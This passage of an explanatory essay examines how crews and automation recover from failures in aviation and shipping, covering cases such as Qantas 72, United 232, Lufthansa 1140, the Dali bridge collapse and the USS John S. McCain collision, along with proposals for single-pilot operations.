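On the Air India flight, the computers apparently worked but had no means of carrying out their commands. The reverse happened on 7 October 2008, when Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. One of the aircraft's three air-data units had sent brief, false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. According to SIDC, which draws on the Australian investigators' final report, two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the computers to push the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall.

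MCAS also acted on a false angle of attack, but it relied on a single sensor. Although the A330 had three sources to compare, its software still acted on false data from one faulty unit because it could not handle spikes with that timing. Airbus later redesigned this part of the software and modified the unit.

SIDC correctly identifies a weakness common to the Qantas and JetBlue upsets, where a rare fault produced false data and the automation responded dangerously. But the source of the false data seems to have differed. The Qantas computers were healthy and responded to a stall that did not exist, whereas on JetBlue 1230 the computer itself was the suspected source. Better filtering of sensor data would have helped the Qantas aircraft, but it would not stop a computer from corrupting a value it had received correctly.

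### A machine that recovers the aircraft from its pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. It was falling at more than 900 feet a second, so at 8,000 feet it had less than nine seconds left. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third shout, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the F-16 came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

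The system is one example of what Hobbs and colleagues call **run time assurance**. A pilot or a complicated program flies the aircraft, while a simpler monitor checks whether each command is safe. In its simplest form the rule is:

*command sent = pilot's command, if a recovery would still be possible afterwards; otherwise, the recovery manoeuvre*

The condition about recovery is needed because an aircraft can be within every limit and still be unable to avoid exceeding one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which no driver or computer can keep from crashing. They therefore distinguish the states within the limits from a smaller set of safe states, from which the available controls can keep the vehicle within the limits indefinitely. The monitor has to step in before the vehicle leaves the smaller set, and otherwise should change the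 pilot's commands as little as possible.

The F-16 system can wait until the last few seconds to act because it does not need to wake an unconscious pilot, explain the problem or get an answer. A conscious pilot can still interrupt the manoeuvre, which helps protect against false alarms.

This arrangement helps more when the pilot fails than when the machine does. The size of the safe set depends on what the controls can do, so when the Air India aircraft's elevators and ailerons stopped responding, no recovery software would have had more success than the copilot. The monitor also has to know the aircraft's true state. Hobbs and colleagues count envelope protection among the uses of run time assurance, and on Qantas 72 such a protection pushed the nose down because a false reading made safe flight look like an approaching stall. Being able to interrupt the machine also helps less in such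 a case, because a sudden pitch-down can injure people before a pilot has worked out that the machine is wrong.

### What is left for the crew

Pilots can reduce the harm from an upset lasting a few seconds by having people strapped in beforehand. On the Air India flight, the seat-belt signs were off, and the movement threw people against the overhead bins. Seat belts protect passengers and cabin crew without anyone having to react in time. However, cabin crew cannot work strapped in, and four of them were injured on each flight.

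Pilots may also benefit from avoiding large inputs when the controls don't respond. A pilot who pushes the stick fully forward and gets no response will naturally hold it there, and if hydraulic pressure then returns, the elevators will follow the command at once. This might have contributed to the Air India aircraft's fall from 372 feet above its assigned height to 292 feet below it, but nobody has published the stick positions that would show whether it did. Training pilots to avoid such inputs would be difficult, because a large input may be right when the controls are only slow to respond. The Free Press Journal quoted unnamed experts as saying that A320 pilots receive no training for losing all three hydraulic systems at once.

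Afterwards the crew have much more to do. They must check what still works, find out who is hurt and decide where to land, without knowing whether the fault will come back. The JetBlue crew landed at Tampa about half an hour after the upset. The Air India crew went on to Delhi, 88 minutes away, and asked for medical priority only as they approached. Indian investigators say they decided this after assessing the cabin. How they judged the risk of losing the hydraulics again is not yet public, but it is hard to see what could have reassured them. The systems had come back for no known reason and might have failed again close to the ground, where a rise and fall of several hundred feet would have been much more dangerous.

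## Failures that crews did correct, and how often they do

The Air India pilots regained hydraulic pressure within seconds. On United Airlines flight 232 the pressure never returned, and the crew used engine thrust to steer the airliner to a runway. Cases like this are good evidence of what a crew needs to deal with a failure that the machine cannot handle, but they don't reliably show how often crews succeed, because nobody keeps a full count of the failures that caused no harm.

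### Steering with two throttles

On 19 July 1989 a DC-10 was carrying 296 people from Denver towards Chicago when its tail engine broke apart at 37,000 feet. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which powered the flight controls. Losing all three had seemed so unlikely that the crew had no checklist for it.

Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, reconstruct what the pilots did. They heard the explosion and soon found the failed engine on their instruments. They could also tell that the aircraft was not responding to the controls, because it kept descending in a right turn while the copilot held full left aileron and full up elevator. The captain cut the left engine's thrust to stop the aircraft rolling over, which brought the wings level. From then on, the crew steered by running the two surviving engines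 at different power.

Controlling height was harder. The aircraft had settled into a **phugoid**, a slow cycle of diving and gaining speed, then climbing and losing speed. The crew added power on both engines as the nose fell and reduced it as the nose rose, learning the right amounts by trial and error. Because the aircraft tended to turn right, they flew to Sioux City, Iowa, in a series of right-hand turns. They also asked the airline's maintenance engineers for ideas but got none.

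An off-duty DC-10 training pilot who was aboard as a passenger offered to help, and the captain had him work the throttles. The training pilot had read about a 1985 Japan Air Lines crash in which the crew also lost all their hydraulics. He had wondered whether anyone could fly on throttles alone, and had practised it in a simulator.

About 44 minutes after the explosion, the DC-10 reached the runway at 215 knots, sinking at 1,620 feet a minute. The right wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft broke up. The crash killed 112 people, and 184 survived. By the strict definition of recovery, this was a failure because the aircraft never returned to a safe state. The crew had found the only remaining means of control, but it was too weak for a landing. The NTSB's later simulator trials suggested that pilots could not be trained to land an aircraft in that condition. Luck also affected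 the number of survivors. Sarter and colleagues list clear weather, flat farmland, a shift change that doubled the emergency staff on hand, and 285 National Guard members who were on duty that day.

### Fifty minutes of messages

The crew of Qantas flight 32, by contrast, had enough control to land but far too much information. On 4 November 2010 an engine of the Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board. According to *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* in Communications of the ACM, the debris damaged fuel tanks in the wings and severed hundreds of cables, and the computers began using meaningless sensor readings. Some of the resulting messages made no sense, and others were dangerous, such as a proposal to move fuel from undamaged tanks into damaged ones.

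The crew easily noticed the failure and the aircraft could still fly, so nearly all their work was diagnosis. They spent about 50 minutes going through the messages and their procedures while the aircraft stayed near Singapore, and they did not follow the procedures they judged wrong. As in the Dutch fuel-leak experiment, it helped to know a checklist's limits. Five pilots were in the cockpit because the flight had a relief pilot and two senior captains were carrying out checks, so some could fly and talk to controllers while others argued about fuel. They landed about an hour and three-quarters after the burst, and nobody was hurt.

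### Taking the false data away

The automation itself endangered Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014. Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze in place, and the flight-control computers discarded the third, which was correct, because the other two agreed. Envelope protection intervenes at a smaller angle of attack when an aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound. As the A321 climbed and its Mach number rose, this threshold fell below the frozen reading, and near 31,000 feet the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

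The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute while the pilots pulled back. They levelled off after losing about 4,000 feet, but had to keep pulling to stay level. The aircraft was now stable, though tiring to fly, and they exchanged messages with the airline's technical staff on the ground. They then switched off air-data equipment that was supplying the false readings. This put the aircraft into alternate law, in which the protection no longer acts, and it flew normally to Munich. In December EASA turned the crew's solution into a procedure that later crews could apply in seconds, ordering airlines to instruct crews with the same fault to switch off two of the three air-data units at once.

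| | United 232 | Qantas 32 | Lufthansa 1829 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Explosion, then no response from the controls | Engine burst, then a stream of messages | Nose dropped against the pilots' commands |
| Diagnosis | From the aircraft's movements | About 50 minutes of sorting true messages from false | Worked out once the aircraft was level |
| Means to act | Thrust of two engines | Damaged but sufficient controls | Switches that removed the false data |
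| Time | About 44 minutes | About an hour and three-quarters | Ample, after the first descent |
| Extra help | Off-duty training pilot | Three additional pilots | Technical staff on the ground |
| Outcome | 112 dead, 184 survivors | No injuries | No injuries |

All three crews could keep the aircraft flying before they understood what was wrong with it, so they could take time to diagnose the problem without losing the aircraft. Much of that time came from altitude. Descending at 4,000 feet a minute, the Lufthansa aircraft would have taken nearly eight minutes to reach sea level from 31,000 feet, but only 45 seconds from 3,000 feet.

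Unlike the crew of Ethiopian 302, the Lufthansa crew also had switches that turned off the faulty function and left them with controls they could still move.

Extra people in the cockpit also seem important, though their value is easy to overstate. A third pilot was aboard the cockpit of the Lion Air flight that landed safely the day before the first MAX crash. Air France 447 had a third pilot too, but he returned to the cockpit too late to help. Studying only successful flights shows which advantages their crews shared, but not how many unsuccessful crews had the same advantages.

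### The recoveries nobody records

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA paper, notes that airlines and authorities collect large amounts of data on errors and failures but very little on the behaviour behind ordinary successful flights. Analysts find human error in up to 80 per cent of accidents, and some people have used that figure to argue for greatly reducing or removing the human role in aircraft.

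The rate that matters for such a decision is

*recovery rate = failures corrected ÷ (failures corrected + failures not corrected)*

and accident files contain only the failures that were not corrected. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that crews face 10,000 failures and correct 9,990 of them. Investigators study the other ten and find crew error in eight. Their figure of 80 per cent is accurate, and it is compatible with a recovery rate of 99.9 per cent. It would be equally compatible with a rate of 50 per cent. NASA researchers made a similar case to pilots themselves in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the American pilots' union magazine.

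Automation's successes also often go unrecorded. When a computer rejects a bad reading and carries on, the passengers feel nothing and often no one writes a report. A fair comparison of pilots with automation would have to include the unrecorded successes of both and allow for the harder failures that pilots get.

The remedy is to start with the failure and then find out how each case ended. The BEA did this on a small scale after Air France 447, when it collected thirteen other cases of lost airspeed readings. MITRE, an American research organization, examined airline and FAA records of 30 million flights over five years to measure how pilots perform when an aircraft stalls or comes too close to another. This avoids much of the selection problem, because the recorders run whether or not anyone thinks the flight is worth reporting. However, MITRE selected flights by what the aircraft did,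 and a stall can begin with a failed sensor, a gust or a mistake. Estimating recovery from component failures would require starting from the fault messages instead.

### Fourteen rescued flights

Sarter and colleagues' study for the FAA is the most careful attempt so far to describe what pilots contribute. They took 14 accidents from 1988 to 2018 that ended better than one might expect, mostly from an FAA database of lessons learned and from airmanship awards given by the pilots' union. They read the investigation reports, articles, interviews and documentaries, and sorted the crew's actions into three kinds. Skill-based actions are practised routines such as hand-flying in good weather, rule-based actions apply a known procedure, and knowledge-based actions are solutions that people work out on the spot because no procedure fits. Two researchers checked each other's sorting.

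In May 1988, for example, both engines of TACA flight 110, a Boeing 737, stopped in heavy rain and hail as it descended towards New Orleans. The crew had no checklist for losing both engines, so they applied the single-engine checklist to each, which the researchers counted as adapting a rule. When the restarts failed, the pilots chose a canal to ditch in, then switched to a grass levee they saw next to it. They lost speed by flying partly sideways, a manoeuvre almost unheard of in a large airliner. The researchers counted these actions as knowledge-based. All 45 passengers survived.

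Sarter and colleagues conclude that pilots matter most when a failure is new and no procedure exists, and they expect this to stay true for the foreseeable future. The cases support the first claim well, but they can't show how often pilots succeed, because the researchers chose flights for their good outcomes. They also deliberately left out the crews' errors. On Aloha Airlines flight 243, which lost part of its roof in 1988, the crew descended faster than the checklist advised for a damaged aircraft, but the researchers did not include this among the actions they analysed. They also credit calmness, persistence and a military background, but without a matching group of crews who failed, we can't tell whether such crews were any less calm. A shorter comparison of five accidents in which both engines failed partly fills this gap.

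The sample also includes few automation failures. Eleven of the 14 accidents began with an engine that failed, caught fire or lost thrust. Only two, Qantas 72 and an ExpressJet flight that lost all its air-data computers, began with false or missing data. Being able to land without engines doesn't show that pilots can tell which computer is wrong.

Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, cite a broader count of major incidents that pilots brought under control. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of them, and no checklist or set procedure covered the malfunction in more than 45 per cent of those cases, or about a quarter of all the incidents. This is strong evidence that crews do more than follow procedures a computer could carry out for them. Like the FAA study, though, the count includes only successes.

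Voluntary reports have a similar bias. Brennan and Li (2017), in *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation*, analysed reports that American crews had filed with a confidential NASA database. They selected 188 of the more than 20,000 reports concerning automation, half from Airbus crews and half from Boeing crews, and 178 were usable. An automation fault came first in 106 of these and a mechanical fault in 46. Forty of the 178 involved an "unsafe act", meaning an error or violation by the crew. The share was 18 per cent after automation faults and 30 per cent after mechanical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The 78 per cent of reports without an unsafe act can't be taken as a recovery rate, because pilots who file a report have survived, have decided that the event was worth describing, and may not mention or even know about their own mistakes.

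Regulators have been more concerned with whether pilots' skills are fading. A working paper for the 2019 assembly of the UN's civil aviation body (ICAO, 2019) called for the body to develop recommendations for maintaining manual flying skills and to set up a panel on training and licensing. It also called for states to identify "automation dependency" and take steps against it. Such dependency matters for recovery only if it makes crews worse at dealing with failures, and the evidence for that is still thin outside the laboratory. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade report on a 2025 conference talk, is a fair example. The speaker, Sunjoo Advani, had asked a senior instructor to fly straight and level in direct law, in which the sidestick moves the control surfaces without protections, and the instructor struggled. Advani said he had seen this more and more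 often. In a survey of 22 airlines that accompanied the talk, every European airline that answered reported training pilots in manual flying, both in simulators and on ordinary flights. But the survey covered training policies rather than pilots' performance, and the story of one instructor carries less weight than NASA's tests of Boeing 747 pilots, which were more reassuring.

### Fewer fatal accidents

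Flying has become much safer while automation has spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death fell nearly fortyfold, from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The latest annual figures are noisier. FlightGlobal counted 11 fatal airline accidents worldwide in 2025, against an average of 13 a year since 2016. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad caused more than half of the year's 420 deaths and pushed the total well above the ten-year average of about 277. There were 22 fatal accidents in 2019, six in 2023 and 16 in 2024, so a single year's count is weak evidence of a trend. The total fell from 73 in 2016–2020 to 60 in 2021–2025, but these counts don't adjust for the number of flights, which dropped sharply during the pandemic. Two of the 133 accidents, the 737 MAX crashes, caused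 about an eighth of the decade's 2,765 deaths.

Accidents can become rarer while crews get worse at correcting failures, so the long decline in accidents does not prove that automation has made recovery better, or even no worse. If better engineering cuts a fleet's serious failures from 10,000 a year to 1,000, and the share that crews correct falls from 99 to 97 per cent, the uncorrected ones fall from 100 to 30, although each failure is three times as likely to go uncorrected. Engines have also become more reliable, and aircraft now warn crews of high ground and other traffic, so many accidents were prevented without a crew having to correct a fault.

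The decline is strong evidence against the view that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, but it is also compatible with Bainbridge's argument. Finding out whether crews have become worse at handling the hard failures that automation leaves them would require a count of corrected failures, which nobody has.

### One pilot in the cruise

Proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots make this missing number a practical problem. The first step under discussion in Europe is **extended minimum-crew operations**, or eMCO. Two pilots would fly the take-off, climb, descent and landing, but only one would be at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. Single-pilot flights from gate to gate might follow. Supporters expect savings and some relief from a shortage of pilots. Before 2025, EASA and ICAO planned to consider the rules between 2027 and 2030.

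In June 2025, EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO would be as safe as flying with two pilots, Communications of the ACM reports. The agency was concerned that a lone pilot could become incapacitated or tired, that a pilot who had just woken up could be groggy, and that nobody would be there to cross-check the pilot's actions and condition. It wants new cockpit technology before anyone explores such operations further. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, welcomed the decision but expects manufacturers and airlines to keep pressing for smaller crews. Pilots have an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely but not to dismiss them.

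How much a second pilot adds depends on the failure. On JetBlue 1230, a second pilot added nothing to the recovery because the autopilot made the correction. A second pilot matters far more in a long diagnosis, because one person can fly while the other reads and thinks. At least three of the 14 rescued flights in the FAA study had more than the usual crew: Qantas 32, United 232 and a 1991 Scandinavian Airlines flight. On the Scandinavian flight, a captain travelling as a passenger came forward after both engines failed and helped with the checklist and the flaps. Under eMCO, the cruise would start with one pilot fewer than usual in the cockpit, because the other would be resting, as the captain of Air France 447 was.

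The case for replacing the second pilot with software is harder to judge. Sarter and colleagues reviewed experiments in which pilots worked with computer tools or with a colleague on the ground, and found that the tools fell far short of a human copilot. In one experiment, a speech system talked over the pilots. But they point out that the experiments used existing, less advanced systems. Their account of what AI cannot do also relies heavily on a 2021 article, and is dated because AI has advanced enormously since then. EASA's objection is less dated because it concerns what anyone can demonstrate. A new system would start without the record of many millions of flights that two-pilot crews have, incomplete as that record is. Tests would also miss the failures the system most needs to handle, because nobody has thought to test for them.

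### Ten minutes without a pilot

On two-pilot flights, one pilot is already alone in the cockpit for short periods, whenever the other goes to the lavatory. On 17 February 2024 the captain of Lufthansa flight 1140, an Airbus A321 with 205 people on board, left the cockpit over Spain at 10:31:30. Thirty-six seconds later the copilot had a seizure.

*Technical report IN-001/2024* (2025), by Spain's investigators, CIAIAC, describes what followed. In the first 46 seconds the copilot unintentionally switched off one of the flight-control computers, changed the weather radar setting and pressed the right rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons. Pushing a pedal far enough to disconnect the autopilot takes about 450 to 500 newtons. The autopilot stayed on, corrected a five-degree roll and a two-degree change of heading, and followed the planned route.

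A controller called three times and got no answer. The captain returned at 10:39 and tried the normal door code five times, and a member of the cabin crew rang the cockpit. The captain then used the emergency code, which opens the door after a delay unless someone inside blocks it. The copilot, pale and sweating, opened the door by hand before the delay ran out. The captain entered at 10:42:04, almost exactly ten minutes after the seizure began, and landed at Madrid about 20 minutes later. A doctor on board treated the copilot. No medical examination would have found the condition, since the copilot had never had symptoms.

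BAAI's *Single Pilot Operations?*, from Malta's accident investigators, credits the safe outcome to training and automation but still urges airlines to reconsider leaving one pilot alone. Both judgements seem right. For those ten minutes the automation did what a second pilot would have done, which was mostly to hold course, but nothing else had gone wrong with the aircraft. If the pitot probes had iced over then, the autopilot would probably have disconnected, as it did in all thirteen of the BEA's cases, and nobody would have been able to take over.

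A pilot's incapacity and the loss of the autopilot are sometimes related, which makes them more likely to coincide than two unrelated events, for which this would be very unlikely. CIAIAC found three other events in European records in which a pilot suddenly collapsed and moved the controls, and in two of them the autopilot disconnected. Both pilots were in the cockpit each time, and the healthy one took over at once. Smoke or a loss of cabin pressure could also disable a pilot while creating an emergency that needs a pilot to handle it.

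Pilots would also spend more time alone. If that time rose from ten minutes of a flight to six hours under eMCO, a seizure of this kind would be 36 times as likely to happen with no second pilot in the cockpit. The risk for each flight would still be small. CIAIAC quotes one estimate of a single seizure every four years among 10,000 pilots. However, records of incapacitation are patchy. CIAIAC counted 287 cases in the European database for 2019–2024, but neither that database nor the Spanish system reliably records the causes. In the United States, the FAA's *Medically Related Pilot Incapacitation Event Data Pathways for Safety Assurance* reports that airlines differ in the data they pass on.

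A device could also monitor the pilot. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) examined ways to detect incapacity and keep the flight safe afterwards, for EASA's work on eMCO. A device that detected the seizure would shorten the ten minutes by calling the captain back at once, but it would not fly the aircraft if the autopilot had also failed.

A cheaper, existing measure is to have a cabin crew member sit in the cockpit whenever a pilot leaves. That person could not fly the aircraft, but could raise the alarm and open the door. Lufthansa once required this but dropped the rule after deciding that it did not make flights safer. CIAIAC disagreed and recommended that EASA have airlines reassess the risk. EASA has since revised its bulletin on cockpit occupancy to warn that leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit can lead to long periods of unmonitored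 flight, but the bulletin's recommendations are not mandatory.

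## The ships Dali and USS John S. McCain: power and steering lost close to danger

The container ship Dali lost its engine and steering when its electrical power failed as it was leaving Baltimore on 26 March 2024. The autopilot on Lufthansa 1140 could hold its course for ten minutes because the rest of the aircraft was working, but the Dali hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes after losing power, and six road workers died in the collapse. On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died. The destroyer's crew thought the steering had failed, but it was working and under the control of another station on the bridge.

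### From a loose wire to a stopped engine

The Dali was 984 feet long and displaced about 112,000 metric tons. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) describes two connected electrical networks. Diesel generators supplied a high-voltage network, and a transformer lowered the voltage for a second network that ran the lights, the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling-water pumps. The ship had two of these transformers and used one at a time.

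The breaker that connected the transformer to the high-voltage network stayed closed only while a small control circuit had power. The shipyard had fitted a label sleeve too close to the end of one wire in that circuit, so the wire did not go fully into its terminal. At 1:25 in the morning, the wire lost contact, the breaker opened and the low-voltage network lost power. The monitoring system gave no warning because the effect was the same as if an operator had opened the breaker on purpose.

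The crew had little chance of finding the bad connection beforehand. The ship had run on its other transformer for at least seven months, and the electrician had switched to the one with the bad connection only the day before, while recovering from a blackout in port. The fault was also intermittent. When investigators later set up the ship's electrical system the same way, it ran for two days before it blacked out.

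Eight seconds after the power failed, the main engine stopped. Its cooling pumps had no electricity, and it was set to shut down when the water pressure fell. Someone on the bridge could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds, which would have kept the engine running at about "slow ahead". The NTSB considered it unrealistic to expect this in a blackout with so many alarms sounding. Boeing had relied on a similarly quick response from 737 MAX pilots.

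The shutdown dated from the ship's construction, when the owner wanted the engine to meet the rules of a particular classification society, one of the private bodies that set and check standards for ships. Those rules required the shutdown. By delivery the owner had chosen another society, which did not require it. The builder kept the shutdown but made it cancellable, so that a false alarm would not stop the engine. A cancellable shutdown makes sense for a faulty pressure sensor in the open sea, but near a bridge it is much better to risk damaging the engine than to lose propulsion.

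### Automatic and manual recovery

Some of the ship's recovery functions worked by themselves, while others needed a person.

| Function | Setting that night | Result, timed from the first blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the other transformer | Manual | Electrician restored power through the first transformer after 58 seconds |
| Two of the three steering pumps | Automatic once low-voltage power returned | Back after 58 seconds, then lost again in the second blackout |
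| Emergency generator | Automatic | Connected after 70 seconds and ran the third steering pump |
| Standby diesel generator | Automatic | Restored high-voltage power 3 seconds after the second blackout |
| Fuel pump for the two running generators | Manual restart only | Running again after 2 minutes 56 seconds |
| Main engine | Manual restart only | Never restarted |

With the breakers in automatic mode, the second transformer would have taken over in about ten seconds. Neither the ship's manager, Synergy, nor the builder had a rule about which mode to use, so the crew could choose. Manual mode had no obvious advantage, since automatic mode would also have let them change transformers for maintenance without a blackout. The electrician still responded well, working out in near darkness that only the low-voltage network had lost power and closing the breakers by hand. He did not know why the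 power had failed, and he restored it through the same breaker that had opened.

International rules require an emergency generator to supply power within 45 seconds. The Dali's generator probably took 70 seconds because it could not start until a switch showed that its radiator damper was open. It met the 45-second limit in later tests. According to the NTSB, the delay made little difference because the ship had no propulsion and was already near the bridge. The generator was also too small to run the pumps that the main engine needed. The 45-second rule therefore helps a crew recover steering but not propulsion, and no standard sets how quickly a ship must recover from a full blackout.

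A problem with the fuel supply caused the second blackout. The two running generators were getting their fuel from a **flushing pump**, a maintenance pump for clearing old fuel out of the pipes. The pump ran on low-voltage electricity from those same generators. The pumps designed to supply the generators had backups and would have restarted automatically when power returned. The flushing pump had no backup and stayed off until someone went down two decks to restart it.

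When the lights came back on, the generators were therefore still running out of fuel. They slowed, and 2 minutes and 4 seconds after the first blackout the power management system disconnected them, cutting power to both networks. The standby generator took over the high-voltage network almost at once, but the electrician had to restore low-voltage power by hand again, which he did 32 seconds after the second blackout began.

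At about that time, he and the chief engineer sent the third engineer to restart the pump, which was running about 20 seconds later. If someone had gone when power first returned, the crew would have had just over a minute to prevent the second blackout, but they would have had to think of the pump while dealing with everything else. The same pump had caused a blackout in port the day before, when a generator ran for about five minutes before it failed, whereas this time the crew had only two minutes.

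In 2020 the owner had changed the fuel pipes to fit equipment that cleans exhaust gas. The crew used the flushing pump because the previous chief engineer believed that the pipes to the proper pumps held old fuel, perhaps with bacteria growing in it, and that cleaning them would take several days. Synergy's managers said they had not known about the arrangement, despite daily contact with the ship. But in January 2024 that engineer had sent an email, copied to the ship's technical manager, saying that the proper pumps were isolated and the generators were permanently on the other supply line. Nobody seems to have recognized what this meant for recovery from a blackout.

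### How much time and distance the Dali had

At the first blackout, the Dali was moving at 8.9 knots and its bow was about 3,200 feet from the bridge, just over three ship lengths. It hit a bridge pier 4 minutes and 9 seconds later. The rudder was centred and the ship was almost exactly on course, but it was passing the mouth of another dredged channel on its right. This made the water pressure unequal on the two sides of the hull, which probably pushed the bow to the right, towards the pier only 200 feet outside the ship's channel.

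By the time the steering pumps came back, the ship was about 5 degrees off course. A rudder works poorly at low speed without the propeller pushing water past it, so getting the steering back was of limited use. The pilots tried nearly everything else available:

- They called for tugs. The nearest was 3.5 miles away and would have needed 16 minutes.
- They ordered the crew to drop the anchor just over two minutes before impact. The crewman at the bow could not release the brake at first, and the chain began to run out only ten seconds before the ship hit. The NTSB thinks an immediate release would probably have been too late as well.
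- They tried the bow thruster, a sideways propeller near the front of the ship. Its auxiliary pumps had shut down in the first blackout and nobody had restarted it, but it would not have been effective above 5 knots anyway.

Restarting the engine would also have been difficult. Its cooling pumps were programmed to wait 45 seconds after low-voltage power returned, so the crew could not have restarted it until about 20 seconds before the second blackout. After that blackout, their next chance came 48 seconds before impact. With the breakers in automatic mode, the crew would have had more than a minute to restart the engine before the second blackout, assuming the generators still ran out of fuel when they did. This would have made a restart more likely, but far from certain.

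The Dali would probably have avoided the accident if its engine had kept running, its breakers had been in automatic mode and it had been using the proper fuel pumps. These changes required no new invention or faster crew, and would have given the helmsman steering and propulsion after about ten seconds, with the ship hardly off course.

The pilots' most effective action was to warn people on land. About a minute after the blackout, the senior pilot phoned the pilots' dispatcher and asked for the bridge to be closed. The bridge authority's duty officer passed the request to police who were already at the bridge because of the roadworks. They stopped traffic 48 seconds before the impact, and no vehicles were crossing when the bridge fell. But nobody warned the seven workers and the inspector on the bridge. The NTSB found that the workers might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge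 that did not collapse.

### A working rudder at another station

An **integrated bridge system** brings functions such as navigation, steering and engine control together on connected screens. On the John S. McCain, the crew could move the steering and throttle controls between touch-screen stations on purpose or by accident, as Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* explains. The helmsman had been steering from the station called the helm, and the lee helm was a second station nearby.

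The destroyer was travelling at 18 knots and overtaking the Alnic MC in one of the world's busiest waterways when the crew decided to transfer thrust control between stations. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists this decision among the failures because the waterway was so congested. Steering passed unintentionally from the helm to the lee helm. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) calls what followed a "perceived loss of steering".

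To a helmsman, a rudder that someone else controls looks much like a broken one, since neither responds, but the remedies are very different. If a part has failed, the crew needs a backup. No part had failed on the McCain, so spare equipment would not have removed the confusion. The crew needed to find out which station had control and either steer from there or take control back. The helmsman did not know he had lost control of the rudder, whereas the Aeroflot pilots in 1994 apparently did not know they had control of the ailerons.

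The crew of the USS John S. McCain was steering in a backup manual mode. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* lists this mode as a contributing factor because it allowed an unintentional, "unilateral" transfer of steering, meaning that one station could take the steering without the other agreeing to give it up.

The destroyer turned left into the tanker's path while the crew tried to regain control, according to WorkBoat's *NTSB releases report on Navy destroyer John S McCain*. The ships collided at 5:24 a.m. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided* puts the last chance to avoid the collision 30 seconds earlier. At 18 knots, a ship covers about 900 feet in that time, less than twice the destroyer's length.

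The NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, so Riviera's headline overstates the role of the touch screens. According to the findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the touch screens' design did make the crew's errors more likely, and the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations. The transfer was confusing, and several of the crew were also severely fatigued.

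According to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, Singapore's investigators agreed that confusion after a transfer of controls led to the sudden turn, but they also faulted the tanker's crew for doing too little. The NTSB was more lenient toward the crew. It found that the tanker had fewer people on its bridge than company rules required, but that more people probably would not have changed the outcome. It also found that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognized the danger in time.

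### Why the two crews needed different help

| | Dali | John S. McCain |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Immediate, from the darkness and alarms | Helmsman believed steering had failed |
| Diagnosis | Found the dead network quickly, but restarted the fuel pump only after the second blackout | Mistook a transfer of control for a failure |
| Means to act | Rudder came back, but the engine did not | Steering still worked, from another station |
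| Time | 4 minutes 9 seconds | Collision avoidable until about 30 seconds before |
| Warning others | Phone call stopped traffic on the bridge | No radio contact with the tanker |

The Dali's electrician restored power without finding the loose wire, which investigators with special equipment took days to locate. But the crew lacked propulsion, and after the first few seconds they had little chance of getting it back, so automatic recovery would have helped them most.

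On the destroyer, the crew would have had a working rudder if someone on the bridge had realized early enough that steering control was at the lee helm, and this could have changed the outcome. More automatic backups might have made the diagnosis harder by adding more places where control could be. A clearer display, a practised transfer procedure and a rule against changing stations in heavy traffic would have addressed the confusion over which station had control.

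The crew also failed to follow the emergency procedure for a loss of steering, which required them to warn nearby ships. A warning would have been right even though they had misdiagnosed the problem, because the tanker's crew did not need to know why the destroyer was out of control. Likewise, the police in Baltimore did not need to know why the Dali had lost power.

### Changes to ships and controls

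The NTSB asked Synergy to ensure that low cooling-water pressure does not shut down the engine on its ships with the same engine model. It also asked for written policies on keeping the breakers in automatic mode and using the proper fuel pumps. By November 2025, the company had begun switching transformers twice a year, which should reveal a bad connection sooner. Investigators had found crews relying on flushing pumps on at least one other ship. One manager had told his crews to stop doing this, but Synergy had not made that a formal policy.

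Another recommendation was to inspect electrical connections with infrared cameras, which can show a poor contact by its heat. Checking thousands of terminals by hand would take a lot of work and could damage them. But a camera detects a bad connection only when current flows through it, so it might have missed this one during the months when the transformer was out of use.

The NTSB asked the US Coast Guard to study backup means of keeping propulsion and steering on large single-engine ships in narrow waters. It had also asked the owners of 68 American bridges to calculate the risk of collapse from a ship collision. The Key Bridge's risk had been almost 30 times the accepted threshold. Thirteen owners had finished by the time of the report, and five of them had at least one bridge above the threshold. Stronger protection around a bridge's piers can save lives when a crew cannot regain control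 of the ship in time.

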